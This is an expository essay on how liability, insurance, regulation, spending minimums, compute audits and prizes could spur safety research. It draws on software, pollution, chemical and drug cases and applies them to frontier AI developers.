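Software companies have mostly escaped liability for defects. Their licences exclude guarantees and limit what the company will pay. American courts usually enforce these terms between businesses and are reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses outside a contract.

In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Delta Air Lines put its losses at about $500 million. CrowdStrike said its contract limited its liability to less than $10 million, which is under 2 percent of Delta's estimate. In the worked example, a firm that bears 5 percent of the harm spends nothing on safety research. Delta sued for gross negligence, to which such limits often don't apply, and in 2025 a Georgia judge allowed much of the case to continue.

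The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. People can claim compensation for death, injury, damaged property or lost personal data without proving that the manufacturer was careless, and companies can't use a licence to remove that right. Claimants still have to show that a defect caused the harm, but a court can order the company to hand over evidence. The court can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove.

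Manufacturers will also be liable for harm that results from a missing security update, if supplying the update was within their control. This gives them a reason to keep looking for flaws after a sale. Most of the extra effort will probably go to routine testing and patching, but a company that has to fix thousands of flaws may find it cheaper to research ways of preventing them.

Free open-source software is exempt if its developers don't supply it commercially, so volunteers who earn nothing from their code don't face the same problem as the implant suppliers. But a company that builds the code into its own product is liable for defects in it. Such a rule would have given the companies that relied on OpenSSL before Heartbleed a stronger reason to pay for its upkeep.

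The directive doesn't cover most of the harm in the CrowdStrike case, because only individuals can claim and they can't recover purely financial losses. Whether an airline or a bank can recover its losses will still depend on its contract.

Many EU countries also let a manufacturer avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The standard is the best knowledge available anywhere, so a company can't use ignorance of published work as a defense. But when no one has studied a hazard, the first company to do so may create the evidence that makes it liable. This discourages the most original safety research, perhaps especially in AI, where much about how models fail is still unknown.

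### AI developers under American law

The United States has no general federal law on when an AI developer must pay for harm its model causes. State courts apply ordinary rules on negligence and defective products, and they are still deciding whether those rules cover a model's answers. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product liability claims against Character Technologies, whose chatbot she blamed for her 14-year-old son's suicide. The parties settled in early 2026, so no appeals court ruled on the question.

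States have started to fill some of the gaps. Since January 2026, California has barred a company that developed or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. In 2025, a Rhode Island bill proposed making developers strictly liable for some injuries to people who weren't using the model, which would help with the harm that markets neglect most.

Two bills introduced in Congress in 2025 would move the law in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, from senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers under federal law for defective design or inadequate warnings. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their models, provided the developers publish information about how the models work and where they fail. Neither appears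 to have become law, and both will lapse if they don't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027.

When doctors faced more liability, inventors developed more medical devices. By leaving liability with professionals, the RISE Act could similarly increase demand for safer AI. But a doctor can't retrain a frontier model or see most of the developer's tests. If the developer is immune and the doctor can't judge the risk, neither has a strong reason to pay for research that would reduce it.

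Under negligence law, a court has to decide what a careful developer would have done, and it often starts with what other companies do. If no developer studies a certain danger, failing to study it can look normal. Internal research can also help plaintiffs, since it may show that a company knew of a danger and released its model anyway. Strict liability avoids part of this problem because the developer pays whether or not it knew. But a company may still worry that its own research will make it easier for plaintiffs to prove a defect or win extra damages.

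### Insurance that pays for research

An insurer can charge careless clients more, inspect them, refuse to cover them or pay for research that prevents accidents. But an insured client has less to lose from an accident, a problem economists call moral hazard.

Whether compulsory insurance helps depends on whether the insurer can judge the firm's safety research. In the worked example, the firm with $2.5 billion in assets spends $161 million on safety research, which leaves a 4 percent chance of an accident. If the law makes it insure against the full $10 billion, and the insurer can judge the research and set the premium accordingly, the firm will spend the best amount, $300 million. If the insurer can't judge the research, doing more of it won't lower the premium, so the firm spends nothing and the chance of an accident rises to 20 percent. Making the firm pay the first $2.5 billion of any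 claim would then only bring its spending back to $161 million.

Trout therefore opposes a broad insurance requirement that developers could meet with ordinary policies. Trout proposes requiring cover only for catastrophic risks, which insurers usually exclude, with a single specialised insurer for the few major developers. Ideally, this insurer would be a mutual, owned jointly by the developers. A developer couldn't meet the requirement with an insurer it alone owned, since that would just move money around within one company.

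A mutual could also reduce the spillover problem. In the earlier example, the three firms that share their findings spend only $300 million in total. A mutual that covers all three gains from preventing accidents at any of them, so it has reason to fund the full $409 million. It could add the cost to their premiums, so no firm could leave the others to pay.

American nuclear operators share liability for accidents. Each operator buys $500 million of liability insurance per site. If an accident costs more, all operators contribute up to about $166 million for each reactor they own, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Every operator therefore has a financial interest in how safely the others run their plants. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the industry created an institute that inspects plants, and its ratings affect some insurance premiums. But the institute mainly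 provides oversight rather than research, and the law caps what operators owe.

An AI insurer would find its clients harder to judge than a nuclear insurer does, because inspectors know a lot about what makes a reactor dangerous, but nobody can yet reliably measure the chance that a new model will cause a catastrophe. Trout acknowledges that insurers in other industries have sometimes set prices too low to win customers, or encouraged clients to comply only superficially. A single insurer wouldn't need to compete on price, but a mutual would answer to the developers it was supposed to discipline. It would probably need a regulator to check its standards and outside members on its board.

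### Harm larger than any company

The most common objection to relying on liability is that an AI catastrophe could cost more than any developer or insurer could pay. Suppose the worst accident would cost $1 trillion, the developer and its insurer could pay at most $20 billion between them, and everything else is as in the worked example. The developer would spend about $369 million on safety research, leaving a 0.5 percent chance of an accident. The best budget is about $760 million, which would reduce the chance to 0.01 percent. Spending the additional $391 million would prevent about $4.9 billion of expected harm.

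So a firm liable for only 2 percent of the harm still has reason to fund a good deal of research, but the accident remains 50 times as likely as it should be. The largest developers have much more than $20 billion to lose, counting their cash and future profits, which strengthens their incentive even if most victims never receive compensation. But if a disaster killed most people or destroyed the courts, nobody could sue, so the threat of damages could add little to the developers' fear for their own lives.

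Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed making developers pay for catastrophes that almost happened. Suppose a model causes a $10 million accident, and the court finds that the same failure had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected cost was $1 billion, so the court would add that amount in punitive damages. A developer could pay that much, and the threat of those damages would give it a reason to prevent the larger disaster.

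American courts would have trouble doing this under current law. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely be more than nine times the compensation for the harm, which would allow about $90 million in this case. Judges and juries would also have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, and experts' estimates differ by a factor of a hundred or more. And the method depends on smaller accidents happening first. If a model's first accident were a catastrophe, courts would have had no earlier case in which to charge its developer for the risk.

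## Rules that require safety work or a minimum spend

A lawsuit usually comes after someone has been hurt, which is too late if the harm is larger than the company can pay for. Regulators can act earlier. They can require a result, such as a limit on a power plant's sulphur emissions, and let companies work out how to meet it. They can also require a study of a particular danger or a minimum amount of spending.

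Only a spending rule sets a budget directly. But a company facing a strict limit may do research to meet it more cheaply, and a company required to study a danger may discover how to reduce it.

### Limits on pollution

In 1991 the business professor Michael Porter argued that environmental rules make companies more inventive. Jaffe and Palmer, in *Environmental Regulation and Innovation* (1997), looked for this effect in American manufacturing from the 1970s to 1991. They compared each industry with itself over time, because industries that spend a lot on pollution control, such as steel, tend to do little research anyway. When an industry's spending on pollution control rose by 10 percent, its R&D spending rose by about 1.5 percent soon afterwards.

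The results varied widely by industry. In 8 of the 24 industries, R&D clearly rose with pollution costs however the costs were measured, and in one, fabricated metals, it clearly fell. Jaffe and Palmer also found no effect on patents. Their figures cover all company-funded R&D, so the extra money may not have gone to reducing pollution, and they accept that it could have displaced other research. Scientists are scarce in the short run, so more research in one industry may mean less in another.

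The design of a rule can matter more than its cost. From the late 1970s, US regulators required most new coal-fired power plants to install scrubbers that removed 90 percent of the sulphur dioxide from their exhaust gases. Plants gained nothing by removing more. A 1990 law replaced this requirement with tradable permits. From 1995, the dirtiest plants needed a permit for each ton they emitted and could sell any they didn't use, so they saved or earned money for every extra ton their scrubbers removed.

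Popp (2001), in *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990*, matched patents with the performance of 180 scrubbers. Patents granted before 1990 made scrubbers cheaper to run but hardly changed how much sulphur they removed. Patents granted in the 1990s also made scrubbers cheaper to run, and Popp estimated that each year's patents raised the removal rate of new scrubbers by about 1.6 percentage points. Under the old rule, 44 percent of scrubbers removed exactly 90 percent of the sulphur and only 17 percent removed more. Of the scrubbers installed under the 1990 Act, 73 percent removed at least 95 percent.

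Yet inventors had filed more scrubber patents under the old rule. After 1990, many plants needed scrubbers less because they met their limits by switching to low-sulphur coal, which had become cheaper to transport by rail. Comparing the two rules by the amount of research would favour the old one, even though it did less to make scrubbers cleaner. Other things also changed around 1990, including official guidance that made plants consider the strictest available technology first, so permit trading may not explain all of the improvement.

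Research on nitrogen oxides, another pollutant from power plants, suggests that weak rules achieve little. Hounshell and co-authors found that in Japan, Germany and the US, inventors developed new controls only once strict rules were in place. In a study of air pollution controls, Popp found that inventors responded to their own country's rules but not to foreign ones. American inventors did build on earlier foreign patents, so countries that regulated first helped those that followed.

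A limit can also discourage research if companies expect regulators to tighten it whenever someone shows that a lower level is possible. It only works if the regulator can measure the result, as a sensor in a chimney can for sulphur dioxide. No instrument can yet measure the chance that an AI model will cause a disaster.

### Europe's chemicals law

The EU's chemicals law, REACH, took effect in 2007. It requires any company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a chemical a year to register it and supply data on its hazards, with more data for larger volumes. For some of the most dangerous chemicals, the company also needs permission for each use.

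Before REACH, companies had to test new chemicals if they sold as little as 10 kilograms a year, but they mostly did not have to test the roughly 100,000 chemicals already on the market in 1981. This gave them a reason to keep using old chemicals instead of developing safer ones. REACH largely removed that incentive and lets companies use an unregistered chemical in product research for five years.

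REACH applied across the EU, leaving no good comparison group, so much of the evidence on how it affected innovation comes from company surveys. In surveys for the European Commission in 2012 and 2015, many companies reported moving scientists from research to registration work, though some found that the new hazard data helped them develop substitutes. Companies have reasons to complain about a costly law, but REACH plausibly reduced some research and redirected the rest.

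There is better evidence that companies stopped using dangerous chemicals. The EU's chemicals agency reported that the volume of chemicals needing permission fell by about 45 percent from 2010 to 2021. Some production may have moved abroad, though, and switching to an existing chemical may take little research. Substitutes are also not always safer. When the EU restricted bisphenol A in till receipts, many paper makers switched to bisphenol S, a closely related chemical that may affect hormones in similar ways.

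The required studies were often incomplete. In 2018 the agency found important safety information missing from about three quarters of the files it checked, although it had chosen many of them because they looked likely to have gaps.

### Studies after a drug is approved

Trials before approval are often too small to reveal rare harms. If a drug kills one patient in 5,000, there is a 55 percent chance that it will kill no one in a trial where 3,000 people take it. A 2007 law therefore let the FDA order companies to do safety studies after approval. Until then, the agency had mostly relied on companies' promises to do them.

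In September 2006, companies had 1,259 open commitments to study drugs already on sale and hadn't started 899 of them, or 71 percent. Many of these studies weren't officially late, because their agreed starting dates hadn't arrived. Kevin Fain and colleagues found that by 2011 more than 40 percent of open studies still hadn't begun, and that the number of delayed studies had roughly doubled since 2007.

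Steven Woloshin and colleagues followed 614 studies that the FDA had required or companies had agreed to in 2009 and 2010. By late 2015, companies had completed 54 percent, 25 percent were under way or delayed, and 20 percent hadn't started. The FDA's reports usually describe most open requirements as on schedule, but that count includes studies whose start dates are still in the future.

Companies have little reason to hurry, because a study of a drug already on the market can increase sales only if it finds something good. The FDA can fine a company up to $250,000 for a violation, or up to $10 million if the violation continues, but it has rarely if ever used this power against late studies. Even the maximum fine is small for a drug that earns $1 billion a year. Regulators have much more influence before approval, when the company loses sales with each month of delay. In 2022 Congress let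 the FDA require that, for drugs approved on early signs of benefit, the trial to confirm the benefit be under way before approval.

When companies finish the studies, the results can be valuable. The FDA approved febuxostat, a gout medicine, in 2009 on condition that its maker study the risk to the heart. In a trial of about 6,200 patients with heart disease, 4.3 percent of those who took febuxostat died of heart-related causes, compared with 3.2 percent on an older drug. The FDA added its strongest warning in 2019. A European trial later found no increase in deaths, so the danger remains uncertain. But without the requirement, the company would have had little reason to look for it.

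In 2008 the FDA also asked makers of new diabetes drugs to show that they didn't raise the risk of heart attacks and similar events by more than 30 percent. Companies ran trials with thousands of patients each, and most found no added danger. In 2015 one of these safety trials found that empagliflozin reduced heart-related deaths by 38 percent, which gave doctors a strong reason to prescribe the company's drug.

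Companies probably wouldn't have spent most of the money for such studies otherwise, since a company that wanted to do them wouldn't need an order. Relabelling other work as safety work is also harder than under a spending rule, because the FDA specifies the question and usually the kind of study. But regulators have to know which danger to ask about.

### Levies and compulsory spending

A spending rule avoids that difficulty by leaving the choice of research to someone else, which in Italy is a public agency. Since 2005, drug companies there have had to pay 5 percent of what they spend on promoting drugs to doctors, excluding salaries, into a public fund. Half of the fund helps patients get drugs for rare and serious diseases, and the rest pays mainly for independent research and drug information. The first three rounds of grants provided roughly €78 million for about 150 studies.

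One trial funded this way tested whether patients could take the breast cancer drug trastuzumab for nine weeks instead of the usual year, because the drug can damage the heart. Heart problems were a third as common with the shorter treatment, but the trial couldn't establish that it controlled the cancer as well as a full year did. A company has little reason to pay for a trial that might cut sales of its own drug by more than 80 percent.

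Companies can't meet the Italian levy by relabelling their own research, because they have to hand over the money. But they could understate their promotional spending to reduce what they owe. The agency has also let several years pass without a new call for research. Only part of the research it funds is about safety, because much of it compares treatments or deals with rare diseases.

Brazil leaves more of the choice to companies. A law passed in 2000 requires electricity companies to spend about 1 percent of their net operating revenue on research and energy efficiency, with part of the money going to public funds. Since 1998, oil contracts have also required companies to spend 1 percent of gross revenue from their most productive fields on research. Much of the oil money goes to universities and other outside institutes, and it has paid for many new laboratories.

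It is unclear how much of this research companies would have done anyway. Petrobras, the largest oil company, already had a big research centre and could count some of the work there toward its levy. A 2011 review by Ipea, a government research institute, found that the electricity programme had produced many projects but few commercial results. Electricity distributors recover the levy through their prices, so they lose little if a project is useless. In 2021 Congress diverted some of the unspent research money to keep electricity bills down. Neither levy was designed for safety research, so the main lesson is that a company can meet a spending target without learning much.

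The best evidence on how companies respond to a minimum spend comes from India, though its rule covers social causes, such as schools and health care. Since 2014, companies above a set level of profit, sales or net worth have had to spend at least 2 percent of their average profit from the previous three years on these causes. Until 2021, companies that spent less could explain why instead of making up the difference.

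Dhammika Dharmapala and Vikramaditya Khanna (2018) compared companies covered by the rule with others, before and after it took effect. Social spending rose overall. Companies that had spent less than 2 percent increased their spending, but large companies that had spent more than 2 percent cut back.

Suppose two companies each earn $100 million a year, and one spends $0.5 million on social causes while the other spends $4 million. If both move to the 2 percent minimum, the first adds $1.5 million and the second cuts $2 million, so total spending falls even though both comply. In India, many more companies started below 2 percent than above it, so total spending did not fall.

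One explanation is that generous companies had spent money partly to stand out, which became harder once everyone had to contribute. Shivaram Rajgopal and Prasanna Tantri found that companies that had spent voluntarily made similar cuts and spent more on advertising instead. Some might have cut back anyway after an unusually generous year, but the increase in advertising fits the first explanation better.

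India's rule excludes activities in the normal course of a company's business, which makes it harder to relabel ordinary spending. That exclusion wouldn't work for safety research, which is useful because it concerns the company's own products. There is less evidence on whether the money was well spent. Much of it has gone to richer states where companies are based, rather than to the places with the greatest need.

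### What the AI and software laws require

The main laws on AI and software safety mostly require companies to assess risks, take precautions and report problems, and none of them sets a level of spending on research.

| Law | When it applies | Main duties | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Large frontier developers publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious incidents, usually within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
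| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Similar plans, with incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Test models, assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect models from attackers | 3% of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |
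| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting since September 2026, most other duties from December 2027 | Build secure software and connected devices, fix flaws for at least five years in most cases, and report flaws that attackers are using | 2.5% of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The American fines are tiny for the largest developers. At its pace in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic would take in enough revenue to cover a $1 million fine in about eight minutes. The EU's 3 percent fine would be about $2 billion, more than the rough estimate of the company's annual spending on compute for safety research.

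Most of the required work is testing, compliance and day-to-day security. A developer could run existing tests on each new model, write up the results and report incidents on time without doing any safety research. SB 53 also penalizes large developers for breaking their own published plans, which gives their lawyers a reason to keep the promises vague.

The AI Act comes closest to requiring research. Developers can show that they comply by following an official code of practice, which asks for a state-of-the-art safety framework. METR (2025), an organization that evaluates AI models, notes that the code's definition of "state of the art" goes beyond best practice to the forefront of research. If regulators take that definition seriously, a developer may need to help develop new methods. But the code sets no minimum amount of research, and a regulator would find it hard to prove that a company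 had done too little.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers most products that contain software, but generally not services that people use only through a website. It could lead to security research if companies find that preventing flaws costs less than fixing them for five years. It will probably affect a maker of cheap cameras more than a frontier AI developer that already has a large security team.

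### Proposals for a fixed share

According to Gan, Yoshua Bengio and co-authors proposed in 2024 that companies spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. The proposal has become more urgent because AI now does more of the research itself. In a letter in July 2026, over 1,300 people who work at such companies urged Washington to develop the means to "pace" automated AI research, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP).

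*How to pace the US frontier*, AI Futures Project's response to that letter, suggests that companies use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for capability research. The customer minimum matters because, in Gan's race model, labs that had to do more safety research put all their remaining compute into capabilities.

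The two proposals would set aside similar shares for safety research but leave very different shares for capability research. In Dean and Larsen's example of a typical company, research takes about 70 percent of all compute. If the third proposed by Bengio and his co-authors applied to that research compute, safety research would get about 23 percent of the company's total and capability research would get 47 percent. Under the AI Futures Project's proposal, they would get 25 percent and 5 percent.

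The AI Futures Project also proposes to deter relabelling by making companies publish the code and results of everything that counts toward the safety minimum. A company that used its safety compute for capability research would pay the full cost and share the benefit with its rivals, so the spillovers that normally discourage research would discourage cheating. Outside auditors would check that companies published the work, and could let them keep some details secret, such as the design of a model.

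A company that has to publish its code may not want to use its best model or methods in an experiment, so its researchers might study older systems that behave differently. The AI Futures Project therefore suggests starting with a minimum of about 5 percent of compute, low enough that little would be lost if companies effectively used it all for capabilities. Regulators would raise the minimum to 25 percent once the rules seemed to work. Even then, the project assumes that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute would, doubling the effective amount that goes to capabilities.

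Publication can stop a company from passing off capability research as safety research, but it doesn't ensure that the safety research is good. A compute minimum is especially easy to meet wastefully, because a company can run a bigger experiment than it needs. Anthropic spends an estimated $10 billion a quarter on compute and infrastructure, so a 25 percent minimum would be about $2.5 billion, nearly six times the estimate for its current safety research. Its researchers might not have enough good experiments to use that much compute. The proposal lets companies donate compute to outside safety groups, which would help.

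The proposed percentages aren't based on estimates of what more research would achieve. ptd (2026), in the forum post *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, bases the 25 percent partly on the share of a nuclear plant's capital cost that goes to safety. But that money mostly buys equipment such as backup cooling systems, so it is a poor guide to how much research AI companies need. The commitment would begin when models reach 205 on a capability index on which the best public model had recently scored 169. Raising the share gradually as models become more capable makes more sense than the specific figure of 25 percent.

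The Indian evidence also suggests that a low minimum could backfire. Anthropic's reported safety share is slightly below 5 percent if it is measured against all compute, but slightly above if it is measured against research compute. In the second case, the company could cut back and still comply with a 5 percent minimum. Because there are so few frontier developers, a cut by one company that had been above the minimum could cancel a large part of the increase at the others.

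### Auditing compute

Dean and Larsen propose capping capability research instead of setting a minimum for safety, with 15 percent of compute as one possible cap. They estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. In their illustration of a slowdown, capability research falls from 66 to 20 percent of compute and other research rises from 4 to 11 percent. Other research would then make up about 35 percent of all research compute, slightly more than the third that Bengio and his co-authors asked for, without any rule on safety spending.

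Dean and Larsen describe how companies and auditors would measure compute use:

1. The company records every job that runs on its chips, with the number of chip-hours, the type of chip and who started it. Research jobs also need a record of their code and data, and of any further jobs or AI agents they start. For jobs that serve customers, the company records whether the results later help to train a model.
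2. It converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, since an hour on a new chip can do much more work than an hour on an old one. AI systems and people then sort the jobs into capability work and everything else. The company also estimates how much compute sat idle because of breakdowns, spare chips or new equipment not yet in use.
3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, likely errors and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it classified as non-capability research. Larger projects are more likely to be chosen.
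4. An outside auditor checks the report.

Dean and Larsen would first put the reports in the safety plans that SB 53 requires, and later in financial filings or another place where false statements carry heavier penalties. A chief executive who might be personally liable for the figures would have a strong reason to check them.

Relabelling is still the main difficulty. A company close to its cap would want to classify any doubtful project as safety research. Dean and Larsen propose counting work as capability research if it advances capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety, so that an auditor doesn't have to decide which purpose was more important. But this rule would penalize safety research that also makes models more useful. A company near the cap might drop such work in favour of a safety project that doesn't improve its products.

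The random sample would catch large-scale relabelling fairly reliably. If 10 percent of the compute in the non-capability category went to capability research, a sample of 30 projects would include at least one mislabelled project about 96 percent of the time. If only 2 percent was mislabelled, the chance would be about 45 percent per report, but if the company kept cheating, a mislabelled project would probably appear in a sample within a few months. These figures assume that readers can recognize capability research from descriptions that the company itself writes.

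Lifland points out that auditors have to prevent a company from misdescribing the jobs they can see and from running forbidden jobs on chips they don't know about. The company might, for example, rent chips through another firm or pay an outside company to generate training data. Logs don't record work on computers outside the logging system, so auditors also need a complete inventory of the company's chips and contracts.

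Dean and Larsen accept that a company determined to cheat could defeat their basic method. They think stronger auditing could keep the error at about 6 percent even against such a company. If that means 6 percent of all compute, a company with a 15 percent cap could be using 21 percent for capability research, 40 percent more than the rule allows. That would weaken the cap but still leave capability research far below the 66 percent in their illustration.

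The same error would be a much bigger problem for a safety minimum, because a company that reported 6 percent of its compute as safety research might be doing none. An audit this accurate could show whether a company had made a large change, such as moving half of its compute from capability research to customers, but couldn't reliably confirm a small safety budget. Dean and Larsen published quickly and say they are not very confident in any given detail, so the 6 percent error is best treated as a target until someone tests the method at a real company.

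Some people who want to slow AI development do not favour limits on compute. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), Lifland and Dean consider making companies wait some months before using a new model for AI research. They rate this about as highly as a compute cap, or slightly lower, and would ideally combine the two. Parekh reports in *AI: Pacing 2.0* (2026) that Dario Amodei now prefers to let a qualified agency block models that reach certain capability levels without matching safeguards.

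Amodei's proposal would require a result, like the pollution permits that led to better scrubbers. A company could move faster by making its models safer, so it would have a reason to choose research that works over research that only fills a quota. But the agency would need tests that show whether safeguards are adequate, and developing those tests is a task for safety research. The agency would also need to know that no company was training a forbidden model on hidden chips, which would require much of the same auditing.

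## Prizes and guaranteed rewards for safety work

A company can meet a spending minimum without learning much. A pull incentive, such as a prize, a promise to buy a product or a longer monopoly, avoids that problem because it pays only when someone delivers a result. A grant pays in advance, so the researcher keeps the money even if the project fails.

In the worked example of a $10 billion accident, a firm that bears a quarter of the harm spends $161 million on safety research and leaves a 4 percent chance of an accident. Spending $300 million, the best amount for society, would cut the chance to 1 percent but leave the firm $64 million worse off. If a government offered $70 million for reaching 1 percent, the firm would do the extra research, and total cost to everyone would fall by $161 million.

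That only works if the government can tell a 1 percent risk from a 4 percent risk. Waiting for an accident won't reliably show which risk a product has, since a product with a 4 percent risk will have no accident 96 percent of the time. The payer needs a target that someone can check soon after the work is done.

The reward also has to match the project's cost, adjusted for the chance of failure. If a project costs $10 million and has a one in four chance of success, no company will start it for less than $40 million, and a much larger prize wastes money. Companies must also trust the payer, which could save money by changing the rules after the research is done. A law or a signed contract is therefore more credible than an announcement.

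### Testing medicines in children

The best evidence on rewards for safety work comes from American programmes for testing medicines in children, because Congress rewarded some studies and required others. Children's bodies process many drugs differently from adults', so doctors can't just scale down the adult dose by weight. Before 1997, more than 80 percent of approved drugs had no child-specific information on their labels, according to the FDA.

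Congress created the reward in 1997. The FDA sends a company a written request for specific studies in children. The company can decline, but if it completes the studies as requested, it gets six more months without competition from generic copies. The extra months cover all sales of the drug, including those to adults. A separate law, the Pediatric Research Equity Act of 2003, lets the FDA require studies in children for certain new drugs.

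A company earns the six months even if its drug turns out to be useless or dangerous for children. This works very well in a reward for safety research, because companies normally lose money when they find bad news about their products. Trials that companies ran mostly to earn the reward supplied the data behind a prominent warning that some antidepressants increase suicidal thinking in young people.

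| | Rewarded studies | Required studies |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 401 requests from 1998 to 2012 | 338 studies of 166 new drugs approved from 2011 to 2023 |
| Completed | For 189 drugs | 55% of the 222 studies due by the end of 2024 |
| Label changes, 1998 to 2011 | About 149 | About 230 |

The label-change counts come from the Institute of Medicine's *Outcomes of Written Requests, Requirements, Studies, and Labeling Changes* (2012), which attributes about 47 more changes to both programmes together. Almost 10 percent of all the changes involved no new study. The reward produced most of the early changes, and the requirement has produced most of those since 2005. By 2020, the changes covered more than 900 drugs, according to the FDA's *Best Pharmaceuticals for Children Act and Pediatric Research Equity Act*.

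*Impact of pediatric exclusivity on drug labeling and demonstrations of efficacy* examined the 189 drugs that earned the reward. Labels for 173 of them gained information about children, and 108 gained a new or wider approved use. For 78, the trials didn't establish that the drug worked in children.

Only part of this work is safety research. *Recent developments and strategies in pediatric pharmacology research in the USA* reports that about half of the rewarded studies tested whether a drug worked, a third measured how the body processes it, and a fifth tested safety. But dosing studies also protect children from overdoses, and children who stop taking a drug that doesn't work avoid its side effects.

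The completion rates in the table are hard to compare, because a company can turn down a request and some requests were still open. Companies rarely refuse now; they accepted 92 of 96 requests from mid-2015 to mid-2020. But companies propose about 80 percent of the requests themselves, so the FDA seldom asks for a study that nobody wants to do.

McGonigle, Naci and colleagues (2025) found in *Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA* that companies finished only 24 percent of required pediatric studies by the original deadline. Doctors also waited longer for unfavorable results to appear on drug labels. On average, the label changed 5.7 years after the drug's first approval when a study led to approval for children, and 8.3 years after when the study showed a lack of safety or benefit.

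The FDA had little power to speed up required pediatric studies. In *Delays in Pediatric Studies Required Under the US Pediatric Research Equity Act*, McGonigle and Bourgeois (2025) followed 137 of these studies, 65 of which fell behind schedule. The agency sent noncompliance letters about nine of the delayed studies, seven of which were still unfinished a median of four years later. It could not fine the companies, as it can for the safety studies it orders in adults. The US House of Representatives has passed a version of the *Mikaela Naylon Give Kids a Chance Act* that would allow fines when a company hadn't made a diligent effort.

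### What six more months are worth

Six more months of monopoly can be worth almost nothing or half a billion dollars, depending on the drug. In *Economic Return of Clinical Trials Performed Under the Pediatric Exclusivity Program* (2007), Li, Eisenstein and colleagues estimated the costs and returns for nine drugs. They assumed that a company loses 10 percent of its sales to discounts, spends half of the rest on making and selling the drug, and pays 30 percent tax on what remains. On those assumptions, six more months of monopoly on a drug that sells $1 billion a year are worth about $158 million, before adjusting for the wait for the money.

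These are four of the nine drugs, after tax and adjusted for timing:

| Drug for | Cost of trials | Net return with six months | Net return with three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acid reflux | $6.9m | $507.9m | $250.5m |
| Depression and anxiety | $34.7m | $242.4m | $103.8m |
| High blood pressure | $10.4m | $40.9m | $15.3m |
| Bacterial infection | $13.2m | −$8.9m | −$11.1m |

The median net return for the nine drugs was $134 million, but five of them had annual sales above $1 billion, compared with 22 percent of all drugs that companies submitted from 2002 to 2004. The median drug in that larger group sold $181 million a year. By the same method, its extra six months would be worth about $29 million, which seems a reasonable reward for a risky study that typically costs about $10 million. Li and colleagues left out some costs, such as developing a liquid version for small children, so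 the real returns were probably lower.

Cutting the reward to three months for every drug would roughly halve the returns on the best-selling drugs, but those returns would still far exceed the cost of the trials. The cut could, however, discourage studies of antibiotics and other drugs with modest sales. The problem is that the reward depends on a drug's sales, not on the cost of its trials.

Later estimates are less favourable to the programme. Brennan (2018), in *Do the Rewards of Pediatric Exclusivity Outweigh the Benefits?*, reports on a study of 54 drugs that earned the extension from 2007 to 2012. The median company spent $36.4 million on trials and made a net return of $176 million. *Pediatric Exclusivity Revenues for Cancer Drugs* found that trials of four cancer drugs cost their makers $156 million and brought in about $1.24 billion in revenue. A research network funded largely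 by the US government led 9 of the 12 trials. Only one of the four drugs gained approval for use in children.

The researchers Brennan cites suggest paying companies a fixed amount for each requested study they complete. *The Use of Off-Label Medications in Newborn Infants Despite an Approved Alternative* gives their cost figures, which imply that a payment of $100 million would have covered the trials for about three quarters of the drugs. Setting a separate amount for each request would be better still, since a quarter of the drugs needed less than $17 million. But a fixed payment has to come from the budget, while patients and insurers pay for the extra months through drug prices, a cost voters are less likely to notice.

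*Examining Firm Responses to R&D Policy* (Olson and Yin, 2018) found that companies were more likely to study drugs with large sales, where they had the most to gain. It found little evidence that a drug's medical importance to children made a difference. Sales come mostly from adults, so a drug for high cholesterol could earn a much bigger reward than one that thousands of sick children need.

Companies also favoured older drugs with less patent life left. An extension is worth more the sooner it begins. At the 8 percent discount rate that Li and colleagues used, $100 million is worth $93 million today if it arrives in a year and $46 million if it arrives in ten. This preference may have made doctors wait longer for information about the newest drugs. The FDA could have corrected this through its choice of requests, but according to *Examining Firm Responses to Innovation Policy*, an earlier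 version of the study, its requests also leaned towards drugs with high revenue.

### A guaranteed market for vaccines

Drug companies have long been reluctant to develop vaccines for poor countries, which can't pay much for them. In 2009 a group of governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to a purchase guarantee for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. Donors paid a premium on the first doses, and in return companies agreed to supply more doses for years at a lower price (Snyder, Begor and Berndt, 2011, *Economic Perspectives On The Advance Market Commitment For Pneumococcal Vaccines*). Companies received $7 for each early dose and at most $3.50 for each later one.

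The guarantee met all three conditions fairly well. Experts could check whether a vaccine met the technical standard, the premium gave companies a reason to build factories, and the donors signed binding agreements. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) reports that companies developed three vaccines, which reached more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives.

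It is less clear how much of this the guarantee caused. Two of the vaccines were already far along when the guarantee began, so it probably did more to expand production than to start new research. Kremer and colleagues compared the pneumococcal vaccine with a rotavirus vaccine, which had no guarantee and spread more slowly in the same countries. If the pneumococcal vaccine had spread at that slower rate, 67 million fewer infants would have received it. That is encouraging, but a comparison of two vaccines can't rule out other reasons for the difference.

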